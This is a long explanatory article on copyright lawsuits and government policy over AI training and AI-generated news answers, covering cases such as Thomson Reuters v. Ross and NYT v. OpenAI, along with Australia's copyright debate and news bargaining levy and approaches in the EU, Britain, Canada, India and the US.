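In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training. A three-judge panel sided with Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Reuters. The case concerned Westlaw, the company's legal research service, rather than its news. Westlaw's editors write short "headnotes" that explain the legal points in a court opinion.

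Ross was a start-up that wanted to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages rated from great to irrelevant. The memo writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes. The court upheld a 2025 ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes.

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only to train software and that its customers never saw them. The court answered that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported.

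Ross took less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes. The district judge counted the amount in Ross's favour because the public never saw the text, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court rules that developers' use of copyrighted material to train AI*. The appeals court disagreed. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Ross already had ten million free court opinions from which to write its questions, and that each headnote is a complete work.

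Ross had a particularly weak case on market harm. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The court also described a "rapidly developing" market for licensing headnotes as AI training text, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. That headline overstates the ruling by presenting it as a general rule. Ross's product was a direct substitute for Westlaw, and the judges might well have reached the same result without any licensing market.

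Lawyers disagree about how much the decision will matter. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine and did a disservice to fair use. That part of the decision helps Reuters, because if a headnote that closely follows a judge's opinion is original enough for copyright, most wire stories must be too.

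Thomson Reuters asked for a narrow ruling. "This is not a generative AI case," it told the court, in a brief quoted by Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The request was sensible because Ross's software wrote no new text. Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to lawyers, so a rule that made every model more expensive to train would have drawbacks for the company.

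Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The appeal dealt with only part of the case, so the remaining issues return to the district court unless Ross gets another hearing. Courts in New York and California don't have to follow the decision.

### Two judges, two kinds of harm

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that training chatbots on books was fair use in the cases before them, but they disagreed about market harm.

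Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and also bought and scanned printed ones. Judge William Alsup found that training Anthropic's model, Claude, on books was highly transformative. The authors feared that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, but Alsup compared their concern to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competing writers. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so he didn't have to consider that kind of harm.

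The judge ruled that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement got final approval in July 2026, Mills reported. It covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

The sum is less helpful to newspapers than it looks, because Anthropic was paying for how it got the books, while crawlers usually copy news from pages that anyone can open. The comparison would be closer if a publisher could show that a company had got around a paywall. Canadian publishers made a claim of this kind against Anthropic in October.

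Judge Vince Chhabria decided the other case, which thirteen authors had brought against Meta. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because teaching children to write doesn't let one person produce endless competing works in moments. He argued that a model could harm a writer without copying a sentence, by filling the market with similar books so that fewer people buy hers. Lawyers call this market dilution.

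Meta won anyway, because the authors had offered almost no evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarized the result as "usually not fair use, but due to poor lawyering" fair in this case. By the end of July, the case was heading for trial on other issues, with no immediate appeal of the fair use ruling.

Market dilution could be a powerful argument for news publishers, because each reader who chooses an article from an AI-run site such as RuntimeWire might otherwise have read a newspaper. But copyright law has never protected writers from competition as such, and people starting a newspaper are allowed to learn its style by reading older ones. Even if a judge accepts the dilution argument, the publisher will still have to show that training on its articles, rather than on everyone else's, made the competition stronger.

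### The fee that may not be owed

Publishers also say they have lost the money AI companies should have paid for a licence. Critics call this argument circular, and their objection has three steps:

1. An AI company deprives a publisher of a fee only if it owed one.
2. It owed a fee only if its use wasn't fair.
3. A judge therefore can't treat the missing fee as evidence that the use wasn't fair.

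The logic is sound but incomplete. Without some limit, a copyright owner could win every fair use case by announcing a price. For example, a newspaper might offer critics a $50 licence to quote one sentence, then sue those who quoted without buying it.

Courts usually count lost licence fees only in markets that exist or are likely to develop anyway. In a 1994 case against the oil company Texaco, which had photocopied journal articles for its scientists, the federal appeals court in New York counted the publishers' lost fees because a workable system for paying them already existed. The Supreme Court had firmer evidence of lost income in a 1985 case about news. Time magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 for extracts from Gerald Ford's memoirs, and cancelled its final payment of $12,500 after The Nation printed the best parts first.

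Judges in the AI cases have split on whether to count lost fees for training. Alsup and Chhabria refused to. In Ross, the district judge counted a potential market for AI training data. Klehr Harrison's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects* called the recognition of that market very useful to other plaintiffs, and predicted that AI developers would argue that their cases are different.

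News publishers have better evidence than most authors of a market for permission to copy, because OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft already pay some of them. But these contracts often also include a fast feed, text behind a paywall or protection from a lawsuit. A judge should ask how much the AI company would still pay if copying were plainly legal. If it would pay nearly the whole fee, the contract is mainly evidence of a market for fast delivery and access to text, rather than for permission to copy.

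By this test, grounding deals show a real market for current news, but OpenAI's agreements to train on the archives of AP and others are better evidence of a market for training. AI companies may therefore have a legal reason to describe new contracts as payments for access rather than training. A publisher that signs such a contract gets the money but may give up some useful evidence.

The circularity objection doesn't apply to lost customers. If someone cancels a subscription because a chatbot gives them the newspaper's articles, the newspaper has lost money whether or not anyone owed it a fee. Proof that chatbots are replacing subscriptions would probably help news publishers' case more than another licensing contract.

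### The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of training models on millions of its articles. The case could settle whether copyright law requires AI companies to pay for news. The Times attached examples of ChatGPT repeating long passages almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the Times had used unusual prompts to get those results.

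The New York court has since combined the lawsuit with others from newspapers and book authors. By November, the publishers were claiming rights to 10.8 million works and waiting for Judge Stein to rule on summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Several of the briefs OpenAI quoted contain arguments against the market dilution theory.

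The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling the court that using copyrighted texts to train AI shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Stein doesn't have to agree, but the brief makes it harder for the Times to present its position as settled law. The news organisations responded to OpenAI and Microsoft's fair use arguments by saying that the companies want to copy entire articles freely (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

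The Times has a stronger case on market harm than the book authors had. It can point to existing licences, including its own with Amazon, and to products that answer questions its readers might otherwise bring to the paper. The New York court must also follow the Texaco and TVEyes decisions, which both counted lost licence fees as market harm. OpenAI's best reply is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses unrelated to news, and that the 2015 decision on Google's book scanning also binds the court.

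Stein could easily split the case by ruling that training is fair use but that word-for-word copies in answers are not. That would be untidy, but I think it would be a fairly natural reading of the earlier decisions.

### Lawsuits over grounded answers

Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in 2024, accusing it of copying their articles into an index and using them to write answers that replace a visit to their sites. They quoted Perplexity's invitation to users to "skip the links". Perplexity replied that the publishers wanted to own publicly reported facts. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. The Times and the Chicago Tribune have since sued Perplexity too.

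The case against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, deals more directly with rewording. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Toronto Star, alleged that its chatbot copied articles and produced summaries detailed enough to replace them. Cohere argued that the summaries contained only facts. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim about the summaries go ahead, because some followed the articles' structure and wording closely enough that a jury might find them infringing.

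Stein had taken a stricter view seven months earlier, when he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over short summaries, which differed from its articles in style, length and sentence structure. The two rulings are compatible because the judges considered different summaries, but they leave AI companies a fairly easy way to reduce their risk. A chatbot that gives a few bare facts is safer than one that retells the story in the reporter's order, with her quotations and best details.

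Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over its AI search features under antitrust law and made no copyright claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024). Penske argues that Google uses its dominance in search to make publishers supply material for AI answers. Because the complaint is about the terms Google imposes, not what its summaries copy, it avoids the problem that copyright doesn't protect facts. But Penske has to prove that Google abused its market power, which is usually slow and expensive.

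### Courts outside the United States

European courts ask whether the company copied something the law protects, and then whether a specific exception allows the copying. They don't apply the four factors.

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached nearly opposite conclusions on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs from simple prompts. The judges ruled that the model held copies of the lyrics and that OpenAI had infringed copyright. In London, Getty Images lost its main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI because the judge found that an image model doesn't store the pictures used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

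The rulings differ largely because of the evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics, whereas Getty had to argue about the numbers inside a model. The Munich approach helps a news agency only with text the model can repeat.

The most important European case for news is a Hungarian publisher's lawsuit against Google. The publisher, Like Company, had reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Google's Gemini chatbot summarised the article when someone asked. Like Company sued under a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.

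On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed that they decline to answer the two questions about training. He reasoned that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discussed training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). He concluded that it involves copying, but saw no unreasonable harm to rights holders in letting a data-mining exception cover it.

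He was tougher on grounding, which he does consider an online use. He thinks Google may infringe if an answer reproduces enough of an article that people can skip it, or if its software gets past a paywall (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company's claim could still fail, because facts remain free to use and a summary of the dolphin story might contain little more than the plan itself.

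*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found to be true. Schrepel's criticism seems right for a newspaper that would lose its search readers by refusing Google.

The judges haven't ruled yet. They often follow an Advocate General's opinion but don't have to. If they agree with him, the Budapest court will still have to decide what Gemini copied from Like Company.

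### What each outcome would do to prices

If the AI companies won completely, publishers would have little to sell them beyond fast feeds and paywalled text. A local paper with an open website would have almost nothing to sell. AI companies that now pay partly to avoid lawsuits would pay less when their contracts expired.

If courts allow training but restrict grounded answers, publishers could withhold permission to use each day's articles in those answers. The American precedents and Szpunar's opinion both point roughly this way. How much this would help a publisher depends on how much of its loss comes from chatbots using its wording. The invented newspaper from earlier loses $312,000 a year to AI answers and might accept $20,000, because it can't stop them. Suppose a ruling let it forbid close summaries but not reports of the bare facts, and this restored a quarter of the loss. Refusing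 a deal would then save the paper $78,000 a year, so it should turn down anything less, though it still couldn't hold out for the full $312,000.

Reuters might gain less from such a ruling than The New York Times would, because a short dispatch contains less protected wording than a long feature. This reasoning would not apply to Reuters' photographs and video.

A victory on training would give publishers the most leverage over past copying. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work registered in time, and more if the infringement was deliberate. At the minimum, the award for 10.8 million works would be $8.1 billion. But a court may count a whole newspaper edition as one work. If the average edition contained 100 of those articles, the minimum total would drop to $81 million, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford. Small publishers that never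 registered their articles couldn't claim these awards.

Future training licences might still be cheap unless publishers sold them together, because a company can do without any one newspaper.

The companies may also settle before a final ruling. Anthropic's settlement paid the owners of the books it covered but did not change the law on training. If OpenAI settled with the Times in the same way, the publishers in the case would get money, but Reuters, which isn't one of them, would get neither money nor a precedent. Even if Stein rules soon, appeals could take years. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI runs out in 2029, so the two may have to agree on a new price before the courts have finished.

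## Laws and regulators that could make AI companies pay

Six days before Galloni's lecture, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that the law would protect journalists from AI companies. He said in *AI in Australia's interests* that nobody should build or train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the creator has control, including over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he said. He set up an Office of AI the same day and aimed to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027.

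On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents publishers, film-makers, musicians and others, complained to him that his government was considering harmful changes to copyright but had released no legislative text.

Even if Parliament passes what Albanese described, the law may do little for the deals that matter most to Reuters, because he spoke of building and training AI and didn't mention grounding. He also said journalists must keep ownership of their work, but Australian newspapers already own most of the rights in what their staff write, so the control he promised would mostly belong to companies such as Nine and News Corp.

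### Training that happens somewhere else

Unlike American law, which has a general fair use rule, Australian copyright law allows copying only for listed purposes, such as criticism and news reporting. Commercial AI training isn't one of them, so some technology companies asked for a text and data mining exception, which would permit automated copying for analysis.

In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, refused to create a copyright exception for AI developers. She said in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that it would let them use Australian work "for free and without permission". She asked an advisory group to consider whether the law should set up a paid collective licence or leave licensing voluntary, and whether a small claims forum could make copyright cheaper to enforce.

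The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended in December 2025 waiting and monitoring developments, according to Ashurst's *AI and Copyright*. Parliament passed a copyright bill in March 2026, but IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities* says the bill deals with online teaching and works whose owners nobody can find.

An Australian publisher can therefore demand payment before anyone trains a model on its articles in Australia, but AI companies can train their models elsewhere. A company can copy The Sydney Morning Herald onto servers in Virginia, train under American law, and sell the finished chatbot in Sydney. Getty's case in London ran into much the same problem. Anthropic plans to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion data centre hub in Queensland. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026)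 reports that the company is expected to run Claude there but not train it unless the law changes.

The refusal has probably earned Australian newspapers little money so far, but it gives them bargaining power, because AI companies want to train in Australia and the government wants the investment.

### Data centres in exchange for copyright

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked to meet the Australian treasurer in April to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform", according to official briefing notes described in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*. By July the company had tied a A$21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright, as Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reported. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces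 pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing.

In late June someone told the office of David Pocock, an independent senator, about a larger offer from the industry. In exchange for a copyright exemption, AI companies would reportedly provide at least A$50 billion in data centres and a fund for creative workers worth A$350 million a year. Pocock called it the "ultimate dirty deal", according to *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws*, an article republished by the Nelson Meers Foundation.

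News would have to share the A$350 million a year with music, books, film and art. ARIA's *Australia's creative and media sectors unite at Parliament House* (2026) puts the creative sector's contribution to the economy at A$67 billion, so the fund would add about half of 1 percent. If news organisations got a tenth of the fund, they would receive A$35 million a year between them.

In September Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation called "AI on Australian Terms", which contained two options. Under the first, an AI company that had signed enough deals with rights holders could train on any other Australian material that its owners had not "digitally protected". Under the second, the company would sign deals with collecting societies, which could license the work of people who had never joined them. Creators could opt out of either scheme only by protecting their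 work.

The option of requiring a set number of deals looks particularly bad for publishers. Suppose the law required 20 deals and 60 news organisations wanted one. An AI company could start with whoever asked for the least. After signing 20 deals, it could train on the other 40 organisations' unprotected articles for free, so publishers would have to compete to sell cheaply enough to be among the 20. A minimum total payment would avoid this, because a company couldn't meet it with 20 tiny fees.

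Lawyers call the collecting-society option extended collective licensing. One advantage is that every newspaper is in the group unless it chooses to leave, which makes it harder for a newspaper to stay outside and undercut the group. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supports the idea because the scheme would help smaller copyright owners get licensing income. The law firm Thomson Geer points out that the licence would be worth less to AI developers if many owners opted out.

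Opting out is hard for Reuters under either option, because it would depend on thousands of clients protecting their pages.

The opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, Michaelia Cash, called the proposals a text and data mining exception with an opt-out, which is a fair description of the first one. The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

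As chairman of the Australian competition regulator, Rod Sims led the work on the 2021 law that made Google and Meta negotiate with publishers. In November he told regional newspaper owners that the new proposals could make Australia a "tax haven" for AI companies, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). He wants the companies to negotiate commercial agreements or let courts settle the disputes. He also warned that overseas rights holders, which would include Reuters, could bring a constitutional challenge, because Australia's constitution lets Parliament acquire property only "on just terms".

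Sims argued that copyright law appears to have the same effect on AI companies in Australia as in the United States. That is hard to accept, because two American judges have found that training on books was fair use, and Australian judges have no fair use rule to apply. This difference is why AI companies are lobbying in Canberra.

The technology industry's trade body also opposed compulsory schemes. It told the government that it favoured voluntary licensing and that statutory or extended collective licences could disrupt a developing market (AIIA, 2025). Publishers say much the same. Publishers and technology companies both favour voluntary deals partly because each side expects to do well out of them, although at least one side must be wrong.

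### How the 2021 law got money out of Google and Meta

A news bargaining law pushes large technology platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Australia passed the first well-known one, the News Media Bargaining Code, in February 2021. It worked through a threat:

1. The treasurer could "designate" a platform that hadn't done enough to support Australian news through its deals.
2. A designated platform had to bargain with eligible news businesses, with a mediator if necessary.
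3. If they couldn't agree on a price, each side would submit one final offer, and an arbitration panel would normally have to choose one of the two.

The last step discourages extreme demands. Suppose the panel thinks a newspaper's work is worth A$5 million a year to Google, and Google offers A$3 million. If the newspaper asks for A$12 million, Google's offer is closer, so the newspaper gets A$3 million. If it asks for A$6 million, its own offer is closer, so it gets A$6 million. Each side does best by proposing the amount it thinks a reasonable outsider would choose, and once both do that, they may as well settle.

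No treasurer ever designated a platform. Meta removed news from Facebook in Australia for about a week while Parliament was debating the bill, and restored it after the government softened the terms. Google and Meta then signed deals with most of the large publishers. Australasian Lawyer reports that Sims' law led them to pay A$1 billion in all. Spread over five years, that would be about A$200 million (roughly US$142 million) a year, nearly three times what OpenAI's deal is worth annually to News Corp worldwide.

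Australia's News Media Bargaining Code is the best evidence that a law can make technology companies pay for news. The ABC used its share of the money to pay for dozens of regional journalism jobs. But the deals were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the A$1 billion went into journalism. Facebook refused to sign deals with SBS and The Conversation, which publishes news analysis by academics, and the government didn't respond by designating Facebook under the code, which would have forced it to bargain.

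The threat of designation stopped working in 2024, when Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its deals with Australian news publishers. The government could have designated Meta, but the code applied only to platforms that carried news, and Meta had already shown that it could remove news from Facebook.

### The levy that replaced the threat

On 20 August 2026, a month after Galloni's lecture, Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a tax that platforms can avoid by paying publishers. It covers companies with a significant search or social media service and more than A$250 million a year in Australian advertising revenue, as Stan (2026) explained in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. They owe 2.5 percent of that revenue whether or not they carry news, so Meta can no longer avoid paying by removing news from Facebook.

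A platform can reduce the bill, possibly to nothing, by signing deals with at least eight Australian news businesses. Deals with large publishers count at 150 percent of their value, and deals with small and medium-sized ones at 200 percent. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the bill. If R is the platform's Australian advertising revenue, it owes

0.025R − Σ min(wᵢdᵢ, 0.00625R),

but never less than zero, where dᵢ is the value of each deal and wᵢ is 1.5 or 2.

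A platform with A$4 billion in advertising revenue would initially owe A$100 million in tax. It could cancel the tax by negotiating to pay A$67 million to large publishers or A$50 million to small ones, saving A$33 million to A$50 million. Stan describes the tax as a price on refusing to negotiate that isn't really meant to be collected.

The News Journalism Payments Bill, which passed alongside the levy, distributes the tax to news organisations, according to OPAX's *News Journalism Payments Bill 2026* (2026). The industry therefore shares A$100 million if the platform refuses every deal, but may get as little as half that if it cooperates. A publisher that expects a good deal should hope the platforms negotiate, while one that expects no offer may be better off if they refuse.

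The rules for sharing the tax favour small outlets more than the 2021 deals did. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) reports that the extra weighting for regional journalists, smaller publishers and media serving underrepresented communities doubled to 20 percent in the final version. Grants are also available to publishers with less than A$150,000 in annual revenue. It is sensible to share the money by the number of journalists each publisher employs, because a publisher that sacks its reporters should then receive less. Private deals include such a rule only if both sides agree to it.

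Australia's News Bargaining Incentive doesn't cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft (through LinkedIn) have to pay because they sell advertising, but OpenAI and Anthropic owe nothing. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the list wouldn't be enough, because the tax is 2.5 percent of advertising revenue. A company that earned A$1 billion from chatbot subscriptions and nothing from advertising would still owe nothing. To reach AI companies, Parliament would have to tax some other revenue or set a price on the use of news.

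Google's bill also doesn't depend on how many Australian newspapers its AI summaries use. The levy may help publishers survive the loss of readers to AI answers, but it doesn't pay them for the material those answers use. Reuters isn't an Australian news business, so it would gain mainly if its clients spent some of the money on wire copy.

### What happened when Meta left the news in Canada

Canada copied the Australian idea in its Online News Act of 2023. Meta responded that August by blocking both Canadian and foreign news on Facebook and Instagram.

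The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that after a year, Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They hadn't made up for it on other platforms, so their total social media engagement was down 43 percent. Nearly a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media.

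A newspaper may lose engagement on Facebook without losing income. Local papers probably suffered most, because many had relied on Facebook to reach their towns and few people went directly to their websites. Facebook seems to have suffered much less. Reuters reported in the first month that Canadians were using it about as much as before.

Google stayed and agreed to pay C$100 million a year into a single fund for Canadian news organisations. The rules limit private broadcasters to 30 percent of the money and the public broadcaster to 7 percent. Canadian outlets gained a steady payment from Google but lost their audience on Facebook. A national newspaper with its own subscribers could be better off overall, but a small site that had found its readers on Facebook might not.

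Giving up news would be harder for an AI company than for Meta. People can use Facebook to see their friends without any news on it, but a chatbot is less useful if it can't tell them who won yesterday's election. The company could still drop the publishers that demand payment and base its answers on other publishers, government websites or press releases.

AI companies can threaten to build their data centres in another country. This would withhold investment that the government wants, whereas Meta could only take away something newspapers already had. The threat from OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be more effective with a prime minister, because the harm would fall on the whole economy instead of on the publishers who asked for the law.

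### How other countries approach it

Governments are trying several legal designs at once, and a country can combine them.

| Design | Example | Status | Can a publisher refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before use | Australia | In force, under review | Yes | The two sides |
| Exception with an opt-out | European Union | In force | Yes, if it objects in the right form | The two sides, after an opt-out |
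| Compulsory licence | India | Committee proposal, December 2025 | No | A body appointed by the government |
| Disclosure of training data | European Union | In force since August 2025 | Not covered | Nobody |
| Competition order | Britain | Imposed on Google in June 2026 | Yes, without leaving search | Nobody |
| Levy with credit for deals | Australia | Passed in August 2026 | Yes | The two sides, under threat of the levy |

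The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved its rights. For material on the web, the owner has to do this in a machine-readable form, usually a robots.txt file. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to following robots.txt when they crawl the web.

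Under an opt-out rule like the EU's, publishers that don't object are treated as having given permission. Many publishers block no AI crawlers, so an AI company could claim the right to train on their articles unless they had objected in some other way. In an October letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group, and other copyright owners said that experience in the EU shows opt-outs "don't work in practice", but they gave no figures.

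CreativeFirst reports that Hong Kong has dropped its own plan for an exception covering commercial use. Its government found no pressing need for one and now prefers voluntary licences.

In India, by contrast, a government committee recommended in December 2025 that AI companies get an automatic right to train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for a royalty. Creators couldn't refuse. A body appointed by the government would set the royalty as a share of each company's revenue, and a single collecting organisation would distribute the money. Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act first. The Indian technology industry's main trade body dissented because it wanted a copyright exception without royalties.

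A compulsory licence appeals for small publishers because a local paper with no lawyers gets paid without negotiating, and AI companies can't object that finding every owner is impractical. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* notes that Australia already has compulsory licences for schools and universities.

But the payments would depend on the rate. If an AI company earned $500 million in India and the rate were 1 percent, it would owe $5 million, to be divided among every writer, musician, film-maker and newspaper with a claim. The New York Times and Reuters would also lose the power to refuse the use of their work. A publisher that could sell its archive for $20 million has good reason to oppose a scheme that would pay it $20,000.

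Laws that make AI companies disclose their training data can help publishers work out which companies to ask for payment, though they don't bring in money directly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on sale. On the official form, they must list the main web domains they have scraped. This helps a newspaper with its own site much more than it helps Reuters, because an entry for a Pakistani broadcaster's site, for example, doesn't show how many of its pages came from the agency.

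The AI Act's preamble also says that anyone who sells a model in the EU should respect European opt-outs, wherever the model was trained. A preamble isn't binding by itself, but the idea is important because a country can use access to its market to make demands of AI companies that will never build a data centre there. Australia could do the same, and Albanese's speech was vague enough to allow it.

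### Competition law and Google

In June 2026, the British competition regulator ordered Google to let sites leave its AI answers but stay in search. This measure has changed what publishers can do more directly than any other. The regulator could impose the order because it had given Google "strategic market status", a label for firms with lasting power over a digital market. It can fine such firms up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

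The order lets a publisher refuse to let Google use its articles, but it doesn't require Google to pay anyone. Refusing can lead to payment only if Google would rather pay than lose the articles, as it might for an exclusive.

The European Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct in December 2025, to determine whether Google was using publishers' work for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair compensation, and whether publishers could refuse only by giving up search traffic. The question about compensation goes further than the British order. If the Commission found that failing to pay was itself an abuse, it might require Google to negotiate. But such cases take years, and Google has fought earlier ones to the EU's highest court.

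Competition regulators can also help by allowing publishers to bargain together. In 2021 the Australian regulator, then led by Sims, allowed Country Press Australia's regional newspapers to negotiate as a group with Google and Facebook. Extending that permission to cover talks with AI companies would cost taxpayers almost nothing and wouldn't require a new kind of copyright licence, but it wouldn't oblige the AI companies to negotiate.

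### Britain and the United States

The British government initially favoured a copyright exception with an opt-out. Musicians and newspapers campaigned against the plan. In March 2026 the government backed away from it, as ARIA noted, and said it no longer had a preferred option. Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* uses the British consultation to set out the choices facing any government, though its headline is premature because Australia has no such new law.

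Commercial training in Britain therefore still generally needs a licence, but AI companies can train elsewhere, which is the same problem Australian publishers have. Publishers have more reason to care about the competition order because it governs a product that Google offers in Britain.

The most far-reaching proposal in the United States is a bill introduced in July 2025 by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would let people sue a company that trained AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without express prior consent. It would also largely remove the fair use defence that American publishers are now fighting in court. A narrower bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

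Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The Trump administration has taken the AI companies' side on fair use, so the White House would probably oppose a bill as strong as Hawley and Blumenthal's even if Congress passed it. The TRAIN Act looks more achievable, and it would at least spare a small publisher from having to prove what an AI company copied before seeing any of the company's records.

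American trade policy also affects what other governments can do. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Australia's levy falls mostly on American companies, and Washington could respond to it the same way. Even if the levy survives Meta's objections, Australia could still give it up to settle a trade dispute over other goods, such as steel or beef.

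### Who gets the money, and who decides

The strongest general complaint about bargaining laws is that they favor large publishers, because a platform with a limited budget will sign first with the publishers that can cause it the most trouble. The Australian levy is meant to correct this by giving more credit for small deals. But on the terms described above, a platform could cancel its entire A$100 million bill by paying four big publishers A$16.7 million each and giving another four token sums to reach the required eight.

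A shared fund with a formula, like Canada's, avoids much of this and spares small publishers the cost of negotiating. The disadvantage is that the politicians or officials who write the formula are people the newspapers are supposed to investigate.

In the week before Australia's levy passed, the government restored a 25 percent limit on the share of a platform's payment that any one media company could receive, AdNews reported. It had cut the limit to 17 percent, but Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the businesses with the most journalists. If a platform paid A$100 million, a company at the limit would receive A$25 million instead of A$17 million.

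Nothing about this was improper. Nine and News Corp employ many of the country's journalists, so the argument has some merit. But their papers also cover the ministers who made the decision, including during elections. Knowing where the money came from could influence an editor even if the government made no threats.

Reuters resisted the British government in 1941, probably in part because its owners had other income. A newspaper that depends on a state-run fund for a fifth of its budget is less able to resist, although the ABC and the BBC show that publicly funded broadcasters can do tough reporting when the law protects them. A fixed formula, set for several years and administered by an independent body, would reduce the risk of government pressure, but the last-minute change in Canberra suggests that governments could still alter the formula.

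### The cost to AI companies

Developers argue that they can't negotiate with everyone whose writing a model might learn from, and that a country that requires them to will lose investment. Pursuit also accepts that requiring a licence in every case could undermine economic growth. The developers' argument is strong for the web as a whole, since most bloggers would be owed less than it would cost to pay them.

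Sims replies that AI companies would deal with far fewer suppliers than a supermarket does. That is wrong if bloggers count as suppliers, but much more accurate for news, where a few hundred companies and agencies produce most of the reporting in a country such as Australia. A law could therefore require agreements for news while treating the rest of the web differently. Musicians and novelists would reasonably object to the special treatment, since Albanese promised protection to them too.

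Paying for news need not cost AI companies much, and a leading one could afford it. Google and Meta paid Australian news organisations an average of A$200 million a year under the 2021 code. If AI companies had to pay the same amount, the total over ten years would be A$2 billion, a little over 1 percent of the A$150 billion in data centre investment that Australian officials expect AI could attract over that period.

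A small Australian start-up might not be able to afford its share, and a law that only Google and OpenAI could comply with would protect them from competitors. The levy's A$250 million threshold is one way to avoid this, and a law for AI companies could set a similar threshold.

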